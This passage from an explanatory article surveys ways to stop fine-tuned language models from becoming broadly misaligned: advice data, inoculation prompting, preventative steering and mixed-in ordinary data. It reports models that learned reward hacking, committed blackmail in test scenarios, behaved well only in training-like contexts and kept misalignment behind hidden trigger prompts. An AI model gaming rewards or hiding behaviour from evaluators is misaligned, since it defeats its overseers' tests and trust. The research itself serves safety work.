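*Teaching Claude Why* gives the last figure as zero in its introduction, but later credits one step in preparing the data with a 19-fold reduction from 19%, which implies about 1%. Under either figure, the advice data did as well as a dataset 28 times its size.

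Training on advice also gave better evidence of general improvement, because a model trained on scenarios like the tests may have learned to behave well only in those scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never committed blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in many ways. In a closer comparison, among versions of Sonnet 4, the one trained on advice also did better on a broad automated audit than those trained on either set of scenarios.

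Training on the advice data takes little compute, but preparing it takes a lot of work. Claude drafts each problem, reviews it, answers it and then rewrites the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewrite, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, barely lower than with no added training.

Li and colleagues found further support for giving reasons. They compared a spec containing five bare rules with two longer versions: one added more detailed rules, and the other added explanations of the values behind the original five. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases when trained on the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

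Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, unlike the effects OpenAI measured. One possible reason is that Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this experiment targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's consisted of mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

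Reinforcement learning can also produce broad improvements. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found gains outside the subjects they had trained on. But Kutasov and colleagues don't expect better explanations to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

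### A model that learned to cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of that problem. A model may learn to earn its reward without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. This is called reward hacking. The study's models learned to cheat in a realistic reinforcement learning setup and then became misaligned more widely, including on tasks unrelated to the cheating. Dubiński and colleagues describe the experiment and two attempts to fix the problem.

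The first attempt was ordinary safety training, which used human feedback on chat-like prompts. Misaligned behaviour disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tasks. The models had learned to behave well in conversations like those used in training.

The second attempt changed the prompts during reinforcement learning to tell the models that cheating was acceptable. This reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the test prompts did not include this permission. Anthropic has since started using this technique, called inoculation prompting, in training Claude.

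The permission changes what the cheating implies, because it makes cheating consistent with following instructions. A model that cheats without permission is acting against its developers' wishes, and such conduct appears alongside other bad behaviour in the pretraining text. Requesting insecure code for a security class had a similar effect on the insecure-code models.

How the researchers applied the prompt also mattered. In the successful version, the models saw it both when they produced their answers and when they trained on them. In another version, the researchers collected the cheating episodes first, then added the prompt and fine-tuned a model on the result. That model was still misaligned, especially on agent tasks.

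### Why asking for bad behaviour can prevent it

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a simpler problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model carried both habits over to other subjects. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect.

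Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training has less reason to change the model. Fine-tuning minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training answer. For a simple choice between two languages, the push on the model's score for Spanish is proportional to

1 − p.

Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% with it. Training's push toward Spanish is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about a twentieth as strong. The prompt doesn't call for capital letters, so training still has to teach the model to use them.

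The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on unpopular tastes in art. In each case, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misaligned answers when the models were later tested without that instruction. The models still showed the narrow behaviour. For example, those trained on insecure code still wrote it. A developer who wants to stop the cheating itself needs a different instruction or a corrected reward.

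The instruction's wording matters. For insecure code, an instruction that described the hidden errors worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), proposes choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour in the model before training, so the developer has to know what that behaviour is.

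Inoculation takes little effort to try, but it can weaken a wanted lesson. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capitals, though this did not happen in a smaller Qwen model. Inoculation is also harder with realistic data. The blog post *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* tested several instructions on a dataset of realistic cheating, and the only one that eventually worked borrowed heavily from the prompt used to create the data. Anthropic reports that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study in which the method gave only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning.

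The same paper cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to using any fixed prompt in training, because a model can learn to limit its bad behaviour to contexts where that prompt is present. Tan and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions didn't help, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation, so the size of this effect may depend on the setup. Where it is large, inoculation has mostly made the bad behaviour depend on the prompt instead of removing it.

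### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Dubiński and colleagues found such hidden behaviour in GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The models answered normally without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers when given several harmless ones, including a request to be "maximally truth-seeking". The same prompts did not affect the original model or one trained on secure code.

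One experiment used the personal details from Hitler's biography described earlier, mixed with ordinary examples. A formatting instruction set the biographical questions apart, and the researchers kept it in their tests. Without inoculation, the fine-tuned model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona largely disappeared when the test left out the inoculation prompt. When the test included it, those models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. A second inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger, so the outcome depends on the wording.

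These triggers are partly predictable. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. Similarity between these states predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording does, which may be why an instruction that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can work as a trigger.

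Moving inoculation to an earlier stage did not solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses midtraining to teach a model the meaning of an invented word, then puts that word in the training prompts. Every related cue the researchers tried raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too.

Two features of Anthropic's setup may explain why inoculation worked better there. The first is that the models trained on their own answers. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the training answers, 21.6% of the trained model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned with the inoculation prompt present. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate fell to 11.6%, and harmless variants of the prompt had no effect. But training on its own answers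 did not help Qwen3-32B.

Second, Anthropic's models reasoned in writing before they answered. In a similar trivia experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included the reasoning reduced the rate under the inoculation prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same data with the reasoning removed lowered it to 6.3%, so the reasoning text accounts for only part of the improvement.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a fix called stratified inoculation. This method uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the unwanted behaviour, and adds clean examples under other prompts, some neutral and some rejecting the inoculation prompt's instruction. The clean examples serve as counterexamples to rules such as "behave badly whenever a system prompt resembles this one".

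### Steering internal activity during training

Steering during training, also called preventative steering, applies the same idea to the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. The developer first finds a direction v associated with an unwanted trait, such as malice, and during fine-tuning replaces the activity h with

h + αv,

where α sets the strength. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

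Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bad examples are most probable when the activity along v is 5, and that the original model's activity is 0. Ordinary training would move the model towards 5. If steering supplies the full 5, training isn't pushed to add more, and the activity returns to 0 when the steering stops. If steering supplies only 3, training may add the remaining 2, which stay in the model after the steering stops.

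Steering requires access to the model's internal activity and a reliable direction for the trait, so it can't target a trait that nobody has anticipated. Dubiński and colleagues report that Kaczér and colleagues compared steering with an "evil" direction to other defences, including a KL penalty. Neither steering nor the KL penalty was as effective as mixing in carefully chosen ordinary data.

Steering leaves no instruction in the training data to act as a trigger, but a prompt that happened to push the model's activity along v might act as one, because it would recreate the conditions of training. The findings about internal similarity after inoculation make this plausible, though they are not a test of it.

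### Mixing in ordinary data

For the mixture that did best in that comparison, Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that a well-behaved model would be likely to produce and a misaligned one would not, rather than sampling ordinary conversations at random. Such examples are evidence of a well-behaved character, whereas a correct answer about the boiling point of water fits both characters.

Ordinary data is easy to obtain, but it dilutes the fine-tuning and can weaken harmless effects as well as harmful ones. The political experiment showed that it also removes bad behaviour unevenly. The behaviour can remain in contexts that resemble the bad examples, such as fishing trips.

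Adding clean examples can even make a hidden problem worse. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model on examples of cheating that all carried an inoculation prompt. When they tested the model with that prompt, 7% of its answers were misaligned, about the same as before training. They then trained on a mixture of 20% cheating examples and 80% clean examples with an ordinary assistant prompt. Misalignment rose to 16% under the inoculation prompt but did not change under the ordinary prompt.

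This resembles the mail sorter's problem. In the cheating data, the task and the inoculation prompt always occurred together, so the model could learn to associate cheating with either. The paper's explanation is that training favoured the task. The clean examples showed similar tasks without cheating, which ruled out that association but made another wrong one more likely, between cheating and the prompt.

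Stratified inoculation also adds clean examples, so it could have the same drawback. Clean examples under many prompts should narrow the range of triggers, but they could also tie the behaviour more strongly to the exact inoculation prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes a variant that allows this and adds a password to the training prompt. The developer can block that password when the model is in use.

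Adding the ordinary data afterwards has a similar weakness. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When they asked for answers formatted as code, the rate was 0.41%, which is low but about ten times the rate without the code format.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | Reported result | Known failure |
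|---|---|---|---|
| Model spec midtraining | Millions of tokens of documents before fine-tuning | Harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% | With 2% conflicting examples, they rose to 31% in a replication |
| Better reasons in the answers | Careful writing and rewriting | Harmful actions fell from 22% to about 1% | Little benefit without the final rewrite; doesn't correct a faulty reward |
| Inoculation prompting | One instruction, but the behaviour must be known | 75% to 90% less misalignment | Similar or even opposite prompts can bring it back |
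| Steering during training | Access to internal activity and a direction for the trait | Less effective than selected ordinary data | Can't target an unforeseen trait |
| Mixing in ordinary data | Extra data and a diluted lesson | Most effective defence in the same comparison | Can hide or strengthen behaviour tied to a context |
| Later training on good examples | Another round of training | Almost no misalignment in standard tests | Up to 70% remained on some agent tasks |

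These results come from different models and tests, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods. The choice depends mostly on what the developer knows. If developers can identify the harmful part of training and do without it, removing it is simpler than any of these repairs, as with the business training of Claude Opus 4.7. Inoculation suits cases where useful and unwanted lessons come from the same examples. Midtraining and better reasons don't require a list of everything that could go wrong, so they suit unforeseen situations better.

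A developer can also combine methods. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents, reasoned answers and more varied reinforcement learning each provided further benefit when combined with the others. Their varied training included definitions of tools the model never needed, and even these improved its behaviour on agent tests.

Whichever method it uses, the developer has an advantage over an outside tester because it knows the training prompts. It can test the finished model with the exact inoculation prompt, with paraphrases and negations of it, and with unrelated questions in the format of the bad examples. If misaligned answers appear only in response to these prompts, the developer can estimate how often real users will create similar conditions. A coding agent, for example, will receive prompts that resemble a code template far more often than a recipe chatbot will.
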